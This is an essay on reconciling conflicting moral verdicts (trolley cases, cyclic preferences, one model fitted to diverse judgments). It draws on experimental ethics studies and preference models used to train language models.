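Diverting a runaway trolley and pushing a man in front of it both kill one person and save five, so a description that records only how many people live and die can't distinguish them. Most people approve of diverting the trolley, and fewer approve of pushing the man. A model that has only the numbers must treat these verdicts as contradictory, but one with a richer description may find a rule that fits both. The verdicts are inconsistent only if no other difference between the cases matters morally.

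### The cases

In Philippa Foot's 1967 version, the driver of a runaway trolley can steer it away from five people and towards one. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* notes that Judith Jarvis Thomson later changed the driver to a passenger. Thomson's 1985 article, *The Trolley Problem*, moves the choice to a bystander beside the track. The driver can justify turning the trolley because driving into the five would kill them, and killing five is worse than killing one. This justification isn't available to the bystander, who would only be letting the five die by doing nothing.

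*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 people to three versions of the trolley problem. The table shows the average percentage in each country who chose to sacrifice one person.

| Case | What the agent can do | How the five survive | Chose the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Divert the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person | The trolley goes elsewhere | 81% |
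| Loop | Divert it onto a track that leads back to the five, with one person on it | It hits the one person and stops | 72% |
| Footbridge | Push a large person off a bridge onto the track | It hits the large person and slows down | 51% |

The order was the same in all 42 countries. Everyone in the study answered all three questions, so on average at least 30% of people in a country must have accepted the switch but refused to push. The sample was far from representative. Of the roughly 20,000 people who filled in a survey, 75% were men and 75% were under 32. Awad and colleagues cite evidence that younger generations accept such sacrifices more readily, with about 45–60% approval among people born after 1990.

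With these averages, a model that always gives the majority answer would approve of all three sacrifices and look like a consistent utilitarian. If approval of pushing fell by two points, the model would treat the footbridge case differently, but it would not have learned a new principle in either case.

### Approving of both

A utilitarian can make the verdicts agree by accepting the push in the footbridge case. *Fresh Air?* (Tersman, 2007) describes how Peter Singer supported this position with brain-imaging studies by Joshua Greene and colleagues. Brain areas associated with emotion became more active when people thought about the footbridge, while thinking about the switch engaged areas associated with reasoning. People who approved of pushing also took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome a first reaction.

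Singer suggested an evolutionary explanation for why people react differently to the two cases. For most of human history, people killed each other at close range by hitting, pushing or strangling, so humans evolved a strong reaction to that kind of violence. Railway switches are too recent for humans to have evolved a similar reaction to them. Singer thought it didn't matter morally whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago, and concluded that we shouldn't build moral theories to fit such reactions.

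Tersman points out that explaining why people believe something is different from explaining why it is true, so the evolutionary story may be correct even if pushing really is worse. But he thinks a better version of the argument is that if we can explain why people judge the cases differently without assuming a moral difference, their judgments are no longer evidence of one. This is a debunking explanation. Similarly, if we learn that the police pointed a witness towards a suspect before the line-up, we should treat the identification as weak evidence, although the suspect may still be guilty.

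Even if the debunking argument succeeds, it doesn't show which verdict to change. People may react too strongly to pushing someone or too weakly to killing someone with a lever. The evolutionary explanation fits both possibilities equally well, so Singer needs a further reason to prefer the first. He can't appeal to the utilitarian principle without assuming what is in dispute.

### Rejecting both

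*Thomson's Trolley Switch* (Shaver, 2011) reports that Thomson eventually despaired of justifying the different verdicts on the two cases, and that she argued in 2008 that nobody needs to, because turning the trolley onto the one person was never permissible.

*Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation* (Simkulet, 2013) describes Thomson's argument, which adds a third option in which the bystander can turn the trolley onto a track where they themselves are standing. Thomson thinks this would be permissible but not required, since nobody has to die for five strangers. A bystander who declines could not decently turn the trolley onto someone else, because that would force the other person to make a sacrifice the bystander refused to make. In the original case the bystander doesn't have the option of self-sacrifice, but Thomson argues that this doesn't give them any new right to the worker's life.

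That last step seems the weakest. A bystander who would gladly have died for the five isn't imposing a sacrifice that they would refuse to make, so the charge of indecency doesn't apply. Someone could reply that the worker still hasn't agreed to die, but then the argument depends on consent and doesn't need the third option. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* also argues that the new view is mistaken, while granting that it is illuminating.

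Thomson's later position makes the switch and footbridge verdicts agree: a bystander may neither turn the trolley nor push the man. Following Foot, she still allows the driver to turn the trolley, because the driver would otherwise kill five people. A model that adopted this position would need to know whether the person deciding is the driver. It would also have to overrule most people's verdict in the switch case, which is the more popular of the two seemingly conflicting verdicts.

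### Keeping the difference

The best-known defence of both verdicts is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is harder to justify than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. Switching the trolley would work just as well if the side track were empty, whereas the footbridge plan works only if the man's body stops the trolley.

The loop case is a problem for this doctrine. If nobody were on the loop, the trolley would come round and kill the five, so the plan seems to need a body to stop it, as in the footbridge case. If so, the doctrine forbids diverting the trolley, but 72% of people accept diverting it, which is much closer to the 81% for the switch than to the 51% for the footbridge. Thomson also found it hard to believe that a bit of extra track could make a major moral difference. Someone who adopts the doctrine to avoid overruling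 one verdict may therefore have to overrule the verdict on the loop case.

Frances Kamm has spent decades looking for a principle that gives the usual answers in all these cases. *Who Turned the Trolley?* (Kamm, 2013) devotes one lecture to who turned the trolley and another to how. Her doctrine of triple effect addresses the loop case by distinguishing between acting *in order to* bring something about and acting *because* it will happen. The bystander turns the trolley to stop it from hitting the five from the front. This creates a second threat, since the trolley could come round and hit them from behind. The bystander goes ahead because the person on the loop will stop the trolley, but doesn't turn it in order to hit that person. Someone who pushes the man off the footbridge, by contrast, does so in order to have the trolley hit him.

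Kamm also distinguishes the cases by the order of cause and effect. Turning the trolley frees the five from the original threat, and the same movement kills the one. On the footbridge, the harm comes first and produces the rescue. This structural difference is real, and it allows Kamm to permit both the switch and the loop. But Kamm arrived at these distinctions partly by looking for what would preserve the verdicts, the practice that worried Powers. The distinctions would be more convincing if they also gave plausible answers in cases that weren't used to develop them.

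### What people respond to

In the footbridge case, unlike the switch case, the man's death is a means of saving the others, and the agent uses personal force against him. Psychologists have tried to separate these two features. In later experiments, Greene found that personal force affects people's judgments more when the agent intends the harm. If the agent instead pulls a lever that opens a trapdoor under the man, his death is still a means, but nobody pushes him.

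In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman used this "drop" case with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). On average, they rated the switch 3.7, the drop 4.5 and the push 5.3. Adding harm as a means raised the rating by 0.8 points, and adding physical contact raised it by another 0.8. Physical contact, which the doctrine of double effect ignores, therefore accounted for about half of the difference between the classic cases.

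People often can't say why they judge the cases differently. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren and Bazerman, 2017) cites a 2006 study by Cushman and others in which only a small minority clearly appealed to the difference between intended and unintended harm. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) examined the same gap between judgment and explanation in a large set of responses collected online. People can follow a principle they can't state, as they do with the rules of grammar, but if they can't state it, we can't assume they endorse it.

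When people endorse a principle, they may be responding to the wrong feature. Among Schwitzgebel and Cushman's non-philosophers, 60% of those who had seen a case where the victim is pushed agreed that using a death as a means is worse than causing one as a side effect, compared with 50% of those who had seen a case where the victim is dropped. The victim's death is a means in both cases, so the principle doesn't explain the difference. The participants had probably reacted to the physical contact and then accepted a principle that seemed to explain their reaction.

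### Seeing both cases

The order of the cases matters too. In the same experiment, the switch averaged a rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came after a push or drop. The push's rating changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. People who saw the push first were also more likely to rate both cases the same (45%, against 24% of those who saw the switch first). They seem to have made their verdicts cohere mostly by judging the switch more strictly.

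Philosophical training didn't reduce order effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, had already found effects of similar size in philosophers and other people. In the later study, they asked half of the participants to think about other versions of each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. The order effects were no smaller for these participants, or for those who were familiar with the trolley problem or thought their opinion about it was stable. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same when the switch case came first, and 56% did when it came second.

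One of their earlier findings held up less well. In 2012, the order of the cases had also affected how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect (62% against 46%). The later study found almost no difference (59% against 62%), though it had few participants in conditions close to the original ones.

Barak-Corren and Bazerman forced the conflict by combining the two cases into one. In the combined case, the participant stands between two tracks and has time to use only one switch. The first switch drops a man in front of a trolley to save five people. The second diverts another trolley onto one person to save three. Other participants saw only one of the two cases. The table shows the choices as percentages.

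| | Drop, saving five | Divert, saving three | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw only the drop case | 41 | | 59 |
| Saw only the divert case | | 75.5 | 24.5 |
| Saw both, if nobody's view changed | 41 | 34.5 | 24.5 |
| Saw both, actual choices | 45 | 18.1 | 37.2 |

Much of the fall from 75.5% to 18.1% can be explained without anyone changing their mind, because someone who would accept either act has an obvious reason to choose the one that saves more people. If everyone who would drop the man would also divert the trolley, and these people choose to save five, 34.5% should still have chosen to divert (third row). Only about half that many did. Most of the shift was toward doing nothing, although that increase was only marginally significant. In later experiments without the option of doing nothing, people preferred to drop the man.

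Barak-Corren and Bazerman expected people to move towards principles they could easily put into words, such as "save the most lives" or "do no harm", and the results roughly fit this. But the two principles lead to opposite answers, so the pressure to be consistent can't have moved everyone closer to the truth. It may also have pushed people towards these principles because they are easy to state.

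### When a case changes a principle

People can also keep their verdict and change the principle. Beisbart and colleagues use trolley cases to illustrate a conflict between the two. Someone who thinks it is sometimes wrong to sacrifice one person for a larger group can't also hold that people must always save the largest number. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015), participants read about a surgeon who could kill one person and use the organs to save five. Most people reject this. Participants then rated the claim that, when lives are at stake, people should always save as many as they can by "whatever means necessary".

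People who had read the transplant case agreed with the claim less than a control group did, by 0.79 standard deviations. About six hours later, the difference was still 0.59 standard deviations. In a second experiment, some people rated the claim only after the delay. Among them, a randomly chosen person from the control group would rate it higher than a randomly chosen person who had read the transplant case about 67% of the time. Nobody had asked these transplant readers about the claim when they read the case, so they seem to have revised their view of it without prompting.

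The change probably wasn't just a passing emotion or an attempt to look consistent, since Horne and colleagues also hid the study's purpose among unrelated questions. However, only about a third of participants returned for the second part. Horne and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may not at first have read "whatever means necessary" as including murder, so the transplant case may have clarified the sentence for them rather than changed their beliefs.

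These participants revised the principle to fit a verdict, while Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants moved one verdict closer to another. Reflective equilibrium allows both kinds of revision. What people revise seems to depend partly on what they considered first, and that order is a poor guide to what is false.

### Weighing without a single principle

A person can judge similar cases differently without holding incompatible principles. They could give some weight to saving lives and some to not using people, and accept a sacrifice only when enough lives are at stake. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can weigh such values consistently.

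In one study, 1,745 people considered a war in which bombing civilians would make the enemy surrender sooner and save soldiers on both sides. Unlike a trolley case, the dilemma allowed compromises, such as sacrificing some of the civilians to save some of the soldiers. Each participant answered 21 versions with different numbers, then answered them again after a change in who had willingly supported or joined the war. Overall, 71% chose a compromise at least once.

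Guzmán and colleagues then checked the answers against the generalised axiom of revealed preference. A person violates it if some of their choices imply that outcome x is more right than y, and others imply that y is at least as right as x. Random answers produced a median of 61 violations. In the version where both soldiers and civilians were unwilling participants, 71% of people had no violations. Among those who made compromises, 59% had none.

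The average answers fitted a formula that is close to

rightness = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s)

where c is the number of civilians spared, s is the number of soldiers saved, and α is the weight on civilians. Suppose that six million soldiers and three million civilians are at risk, and that each civilian sacrificed saves two soldiers. When nobody was willing, α was 0.61, and the formula recommends sparing about 1.3 million civilians and saving 3.4 million soldiers. When the soldiers had volunteered, α rose to 0.80, and the best compromise is about two million of each. The answers changed, but for a reason that most people would accept.

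In Greene's theory, the emotional reaction against harming someone works like an absolute prohibition, which leaves little room for compromise. Greene replied that the theory doesn't rule out compromise. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues respond in *Reply to Greene* (2023) that the theory still can't explain why the compromises were so consistent.

This weakens the case for making all verdicts about sacrificing people follow one principle. But the war study varied numbers and willingness, not whether a death was a means or a side effect, so it doesn't show that people weigh the footbridge and switch cases consistently. Consistent weights can also be wrong, since someone who gave civilians no weight would pass the same test.

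### What a learner would do

Suppose a model is trained on equal numbers of switch and footbridge verdicts, with the approval rates that Awad and colleagues found. If the data record only the number of deaths, the two cases are identical inputs, and the model would give approval the overall rate of 66% in both. If it then output the more likely answer, it would approve of both acts, but only because the data don't distinguish them.

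If the file also records whether a death is a means, the model can predict 81% for the switch and 51% for the footbridge. This shortens the description of the data by about 0.074 bits per verdict, so if the distinction takes 20 bits to state, it shortens the total description after about 270 verdicts. The saving is small because people are almost evenly split on the footbridge, so even a model that treats the case separately can't predict an individual's answer well. The distinction takes the same number of bits to state however many kinds of case it covers, so savings on verdicts about transplants or bombing civilians could help offset those bits, while an exception that mentioned only footbridges would save nothing on those verdicts.

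These savings don't show that the model has found the right distinction, because "uses personal force" separates the switch from the footbridge just as well as "harms someone as a means". To tell these features apart, a model needs cases where only one is present. In the drop case, someone is killed as a means without being pushed. Personal force occurs without using anyone as a means when someone running to the switch accidentally knocks a person off the bridge.

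If a developer leaves physical contact out of the data as morally irrelevant, the model could be less accurate about the remaining feature, harm as a means. Given Schwitzgebel and Cushman's average ratings for only the switch and the push, the model would attribute the whole 1.6-point difference to that feature. Their drop case puts its effect at 0.8 points, so the model would give it twice the weight it should. The non-philosophers who endorsed the doctrine more often after seeing the push seem to have made a similar mistake. It would be better to record physical contact while the model learns, and then remove its effect from the final verdicts.

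A model that uses only means and force as features must treat the loop and drop cases alike, because both use a body to stop the trolley and neither requires a push. Yet 72% of participants in the 42-country study accepted the loop, while only 41% of Barak-Corren and Bazerman's participants chose the drop. The samples and wording differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. If the gap persisted in a single study, the model would need something like Kamm's finer distinction, or a simpler one, such as whether the agent moves the victim into the trolley's path.

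### Language models

A language model could reject both diverting and pushing merely because it tends to answer "no", as most of the chatbots that Cheung and colleagues tested tended to do. Trolley questions usually ask whether the agent should act, so such a model would give the same answer in both cases. Its answers would match Thomson's later view, and a test that compared only the two verdicts would count them as coherent.

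Lee and colleagues' method of pairing questions can expose this. A developer could ask the model whether to divert the trolley, and then whether to stop someone else who is about to divert it. Two "no" answers could also come from the view that diverting is permissible but not required, so it would help to ask whether each act is permissible.

A language model has probably been trained on many discussions of the classic cases, including the standard verdicts and the doctrine of double effect. If it judges flipping the switch permissible but not pushing the man, it may be repeating its training text. New cases with the same structure but no trolleys would better test whether it has learned the distinction behind those verdicts. Developers could also present both cases in a single conversation and vary which comes first, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman did with philosophers, to see whether the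 first verdict changes the second.

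## Should cyclic moral preferences be forced into a ranking?

Cycles are harder to spot than two conflicting trolley verdicts, which anyone can compare. A person who always favours the kidney patient who ranks higher on two of three features can end up choosing X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. No ranking matches all three verdicts, so a model that has to rank the patients must overrule at least one verdict. Whether this corrects a mistake depends largely on where the cycle came from.

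### Where cycles come from

Some cycles are only noise. Suppose a person ranks X above Y and Y above Z, and answers each question in line with this ranking with probability p, independently of the other answers. The three answers form a cycle with probability

p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)

With p at 86.4%, the average stability of participants' answers in the evenly split kidney case, about 12% of triples would be cyclic even if everyone had a consistent ranking. Asking each question many times and taking the more frequent answer removes these cycles, because that answer follows the ranking. The feature-counting cycle would remain, since that person gives the same three answers every time.

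A group's majority preferences can also form a cycle even when each member's preferences are consistent, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. Suppose a third of people rank the patients X, Y, Z, a third rank them Z, X, Y, and a third rank them Y, Z, X. Two thirds then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. The arithmetic is the same as in the feature-counting example, with groups of people in place of features.

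Pooled percentages can sometimes show that some individuals have cyclic preferences, so the group's cycle is more than a Condorcet cycle. Anyone with a consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so if everyone has a consistent ranking, the three percentages can't total more than 200. Random slips don't raise this limit. If 70% of people choose X over Y, 70% choose Y over Z and 70% choose Z over X, the total is 210, and at least 10% of them must have cyclic preferences.

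Condorcet cycles are rare when there are few options. If three people choose rankings of three options at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce one. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that the chance of at least one cycle rapidly approaches certainty as the number of options grows, even if some rankings are more popular than others. The result matters for language models, which can write countless answers to one question, but less for a choice between a few patients, especially since people's moral rankings are far from random.

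### Cycles in human choices

In 1954, Kenneth May asked students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. Each partner ranked first on one of three features (intelligence, looks and wealth), second on another and third on the last. A sizeable minority chose in a cycle. Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments used a series of gambles in which the chance of winning rose slightly from one gamble to the next while the prize fell. Several participants chose the bigger prize when they compared neighbouring gambles, but the better chance when they compared the first and last.

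Tversky repeated the choices many times, so slips are unlikely to explain the cycles. But he chose participants who had shown signs of the pattern in a preliminary session, so the experiments are better evidence that stable cycles exist than that they are common. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) cites May and Tversky for the claim that aggregated human judgments are routinely intransitive, but both studied individuals, and neither studied moral judgments.

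The war study by Guzmán and colleagues comes closer to testing for moral cycles, because the axiom they checked rules out cycles in the moral judgments implied by people's choices. When neither soldiers nor civilians were willing, 29% of people violated the axiom. They answered each version only once under those conditions, so they may have had cyclic values or may just have made mistakes.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) analyses human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should hit. A mixture of three rankings described the answers. The main one, with 59% of the weight, favours sparing children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. Another, with 26%, favours sparing doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. These data pool many people's answers, so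 they can't show whether any individual's judgments were cyclic.

### Cycles that philosophers defend

Rachels (1998) argues that some cyclic judgments about value are correct. Carlson's *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* quotes one of the examples. Outcome A is one year of excruciating agony, B is 100 years of slightly milder pain, C is 10,000 years of pain slightly milder than that, and so on to Z, which is mild pain for 10⁵⁰ years. A small drop in intensity hardly makes up for a hundredfold increase in duration, so each outcome seems better than the next. Yet Z seems better than A, because no amount of mild pain seems as bad as a year of agony. Philosophers call this a spectrum argument.

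Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, offers the Essentially Comparative View, on which all these judgments could be true. It holds that the goodness of an outcome depends partly on the alternative, whereas the Internal Aspects View holds that it depends only on the outcome itself. On the Essentially Comparative View, duration could matter most when someone compares A with B, and intensity when they compare A with Z.

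*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a man attached to a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. He receives $10,000 each time he moves up a setting, and he can't go back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the higher one. But at 1,000 he would gladly give back all $10 million to return to 0. Quinn accepts these preferences and concludes that the man should choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it.

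The preferences look doubtful, however. If avoiding the pain of all 1,000 steps is worth more than $10 million to him, avoiding the pain of the average step is worth more than $10,000, so some steps must be a bad bargain even though he can't feel them. A defender of the self-torturer would have to deny that pain can get worse by amounts too small to notice.

*Supererogation and Obligation* (Kamm, 1985) raised a puzzle about what people may do rather than what is better. Suppose someone who has promised to meet a friend passes a collapsing building with a person trapped inside. They may break the promise to attempt a dangerous rescue. If their only options are to attempt the rescue or stay safe, they may stay safe, because such a rescue is supererogatory, meaning it goes beyond duty. But they may not break the promise just to do nothing. Self-interest may therefore take precedence over the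 rescue, and the rescue over the promise, but self-interest may not take precedence over the promise.

A model that permitted any act that scored at least as high as the alternative could not reproduce these answers. But the answers don't require a cycle in value. Suppose the rescue is best, keeping the promise is second best and doing nothing is worst, and people must choose the better of two acts unless it requires too great a sacrifice. This gives all three answers, since only the rescue requires a great sacrifice. A model can therefore rank the acts and still reproduce the answers, provided it also records how much the agent would sacrifice in each.

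### The case for transitivity

John Broome holds that betterness is transitive as a matter of logic. "Better than" is the comparative of "good", just as "taller than" is the comparative of "tall", and if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Cal, then Ann must be taller than Cal. The argument is convincing if "better" means "has more goodness", but Temkin can reply that outcomes don't have a fixed amount of goodness to compare.

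Michael Huemer defends transitivity by combining the options. Suppose three options don't affect each other, and A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. If someone gets the better option in each of the three comparisons, the combined result should be better too. So A, B and C together should be better than B, C and A together, but these are the same three things. A critic can avoid this contradiction only by denying that independent improvements add up to an overall improvement, and people assume that they do whenever they make several unrelated decisions.

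In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) considers a practical problem with cyclic preferences. In one example, a dean offers someone a job on contract A, B or C, and the person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. They pay $20 each time they swap their contract for one they prefer, so after three swaps they have their first contract back and have lost $60. They could limit the loss by refusing to keep trading, but defenders of money-pump arguments treat the lost money only as a vivid sign that something is wrong with the preferences.

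A hospital could have a similar problem if it reassigned a kidney whenever a model judged that another patient had a better claim. The kidney would go from Y to X, from X to Z and from Z back to Y until it was unusable. A rule against reassignment would prevent this, but who received the kidney would then depend on which patient the hospital considered first. Neither example shows which preference is mistaken.

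Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, applies the reasoning of the spectrum arguments to outcomes that mix good and bad experiences. It then implies that something good is worse than something that isn't good, unless defenders of the arguments give up the idea of goodness. This is much harder to accept than a cycle among degrees of pain, though such a cycle is also strange. Nebel thinks nothing good can be worse than something that isn't good, and therefore rejects the spectrum arguments.

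If betterness is transitive, at least one judgment in Rachels's sequence is false, even though each seems right. *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample* attributes the error partly to similarity-based decision-making, in which people neglect a feature on which two options are almost alike. They neglect the small drop in the pain's intensity at each step, but these drops add up to the whole difference between agony and mild pain. Tversky's participants seem to have neglected small differences in the chance of winning in the same way. Thomas argues in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?* that vagueness may often be the most natural diagnosis, which would help explain why nobody can point to the false step.

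Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) explain a spectrum of populations in a related way. They argue that some populations are only almost better than the ones before them, and that "almost better" is not transitive. They compare this to Condorcet's paradox, and the comparison also works for Rachels's example. Suppose a person thinks that some pain may be so severe that no amount of milder pain could be as bad, but doesn't know where the line between the two is. It could fall in any of the 25 gaps between A and Z, or there could be no line. A is better than B unless the line falls between them, and Z is better than A unless there is no line.

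If all 26 possibilities are equally likely, every judgment in the cycle has a 25/26, or 96%, chance of being true. The judgments can't all be true, but the person can be 96% confident of each without making a mistake. A model trained on this person's judgments could keep those percentages without claiming that betterness is cyclic. If it had to produce one ranking, it would have to reject one of the judgments, and the person doesn't know which one is false.

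### Describing options by their alternatives

Describing the options more finely can remove any cycle. "Z gets the kidney instead of X" and "Z gets the kidney instead of Y" could count as different options, so a person can favour Z in one comparison and not the other. This is sometimes reasonable. If the hospital has promised the kidney to X, giving it to Z breaks a promise, but only when X is the alternative. Kamm's puzzle allows a similar treatment, because doing nothing wrongs the friend only if the person could have kept the promise.

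However, if an option counts as a new one whenever it is compared with a different alternative, transitivity no longer rules out any set of verdicts. The three comparisons between X, Y and Z would involve six different options, each appearing only once, so the verdicts could not form a cycle. Describing the verdicts also takes many more bits. A ranking of 50 options takes about 214 bits (log₂ 50!), while separate verdicts on all 1,225 pairs take 1,225. Separate verdicts also give a model no way to predict a new comparison from old ones.

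Broome allows a finer description only if the difference can justify a different preference. A broken promise would qualify, but the mere presence of another patient would not. This restriction keeps transitivity meaningful, but people must decide what counts as a justification before they can tell whether their preferences are consistent.

### What a Bradley-Terry model does

Developers often train language models on comparisons between two answers, and commonly fit the comparisons with a Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option a score r and sets

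P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rₐ − r_b)))

The probability depends only on the difference between two scores, so the model can't represent a cycle. Suppose people choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, each 70% of the time. Raising X's score would improve the prediction for X against Y but worsen it for X against Z. The best fit gives all three options the same score and predicts 50% for each pair.

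A model that could predict 70% would need about 0.88 bits per comparison (−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3). The Bradley-Terry model needs 1 bit, the same as a model that had learned nothing. A developer who looked only at the scores could not tell this cycle from complete indifference. The philosophy paper *Can an irrational agent reason himself to rationality?* (2010) also arrives at indifference in considering how an agent with infinitely many options should repair intransitive preferences.

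*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with unlimited data and a separate score for every option, a Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their Borda scores. An option's Borda score is the probability that people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. In the symmetric cycle, every Borda score is 50%, so the options tie. If only 60% of people choose Z over X, the scores differ and the model produces a ranking.

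| Comparison | People's choices | Best Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 70% | 53% |
| Y over Z | 70% | 53% |
| Z over X | 60% | 43% |

The model now ranks X first and Z last, although most people prefer Z to X. Further training on these scores can exaggerate the small differences between them. In the standard method, training ideally makes an answer's probability proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the three answers start out equally likely and β is 10, the trained model answers X 75% of the time, Y 20% and Z 5%.

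### Models that can represent cycles

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, introduced the General Preference Model, which describes each option with several numbers instead of one score. In the simplest version, option A has two numbers, a₁ and a₂, which one can picture as an arrow on a flat surface. The score for A over B is

s(A over B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

For arrows of length 1, this score is the sine of the angle from A to B. If X, Y and Z point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with a score of 0.866. Putting this score in place of the difference in the Bradley-Terry formula gives each win a probability of 70.4%, which almost exactly reproduces the cycle that the Bradley-Terry model missed.

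The researchers tested the model on four sets of cyclic preferences built from ratings of AI answers. The model predicted all the preferences correctly, while Bradley-Terry models scored between 50% and 63%. The paper compares those lower scores to random guessing, but even the best ranking can get only two of the three preferences in a cycle right, so 63% is close to the maximum. The test shows that the model can learn cycles, but it doesn't measure how often real preferences contain them.

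In the two-number version, each option beats only those within half a turn of it in one direction, so no fourth option can beat X, Y and Z at once. This would be a serious flaw in a moral model, because a patient with the strongest claim on every feature should beat the others even if the others form a cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that adding more numbers helps, but no fixed quantity is enough for every possible cycle. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary Bradley-Terry score difference to the cyclic score, so an option with a high enough Bradley-Terry score can beat every option in a cycle.

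On RewardBench 2, a test of choosing good answers over bad ones, the best hybrid version scored 70.95% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The Bradley-Terry model scored 70.10% and the best General Preference Model 70.08%. These differences are small, and there is little reason to expect cycles in this kind of test. The cyclic part of the hybrid may also have learned some of the ordinary ranking, so a developer can't identify the cyclic preferences from that part alone.

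After fitting a cycle, a developer still has to decide what the model should answer. Nash learning from human feedback searches for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat more than half the time. For a single question, this mixture is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery, as Halpern and colleagues explain. For the cycle in the table, it gives X 40%, Y 20% and Z 40%. Z gets as large a share as X because it beats X. Liu and colleagues proved that the method mixes answers exactly when no single answer would win a majority against every other.

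The practical versions can lose this advantage. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented Direct Nash Optimization in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. After three rounds, its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o had risen from 31.7% to 45.3%. But the practical method uses another language model to rate each answer and builds its comparisons from those ratings. Because numerical ratings put the answers in order, one round of them can't contain a cycle, so the improvement is not evidence that representing cycles helps. GPT-4o also supplied example answers for the training and judged the results.

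A lottery may not be the right kind of answer to a moral question. Drawing lots can be a fair way to allocate a kidney between patients with equal claims. But if a doctor asks which patient has the stronger claim, a random answer gives no reason to favour the patient it picks, and another doctor asking about the same case might get a different answer.

### Deciding which cycles to keep

Cycles in training data may come from language models rather than people, since developers often use models to compare answers. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7% of GPT-4o's testable judgments on long answers and in 15.3% of Gemini 2.5's. Although cycles tend to become rarer in larger models, Chawla and colleagues found evidence of structured inconsistency in all seven models they tested. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old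 woman, but it would sacrifice the old woman before the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders and with four wordings, and the inconsistencies remained when they held order and wording fixed. Their test is stricter than a search for cycles. For example, a model fails it by choosing x over y 90% of the time and y over z 60% of the time, but x over z only 80% of the time. Violations like this rule out a single ranking with equal noise for every option. A stable cycle would also rule out the formula Mazeika and colleagues used, in which some options' scores vary more than others', but these violations don't.

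Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model contains several consistent rankings and draws on different ones at different times. A mixture of rankings often predicted new comparisons better than a single ranking did. In moral cases, they take this as a sign of plural values. But they found the same pattern when they asked models which US cities had more people. Denver is 19th by population, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Evidence of several rankings therefore doesn't show that each deserves respect, because some may be persistent errors.

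Researchers could test whether a ranking would correct a person's cycle by first repeating the questions to remove noise, then showing the person what they ignored in each verdict. Someone who chose Z over X by counting features may have overlooked that X would gain 20 more years of life, while Z's advantages were a week of waiting and one extra hour of work. If they change their verdict after seeing this, the ranking has probably corrected an error. If they think the advantages balance exactly, the three patients have equal claims, and the Bradley-Terry model's equal scores are correct.

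A cycle between groups needs different treatment, because showing people their own verdicts may reveal no mistake. If a third of people hold each of the three rankings, any single ranking sides with a minority on at least one comparison. A developer may still need a single ranking for a hospital that can't leave the decision open. Since each person's judgments were already consistent, the developer would have to justify that ranking by the fairness of the procedure used to settle the disagreement.

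## Whose judgments disappear when one model fits everyone?

Suppose 100 people judge whether it is wrong to gather firewood on a neighbour's land without asking. Eighty say it is wrong, and the other 20 accept it because custom in their villages lets anyone take fallen wood. If the training data describe the act but not the local custom, a model receives the same case 100 times with conflicting labels. It learns an 80% probability that the act is judged wrong, and if it has to choose one answer, it condemns the act every time, even in the villages where taking the wood wrongs nobody.

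If the data also record the custom, the model can accept the act where the custom exists and condemn it elsewhere. It then matches all 100 verdicts without contradiction. Pressure towards a short description favours this solution, because the verdicts take about 72 bits to encode without the custom (100 × 0.72), while a clause about the custom might take ten. The 20 verdicts disappear when the data leave out the custom, and a more compact model would neither cause nor prevent that loss.

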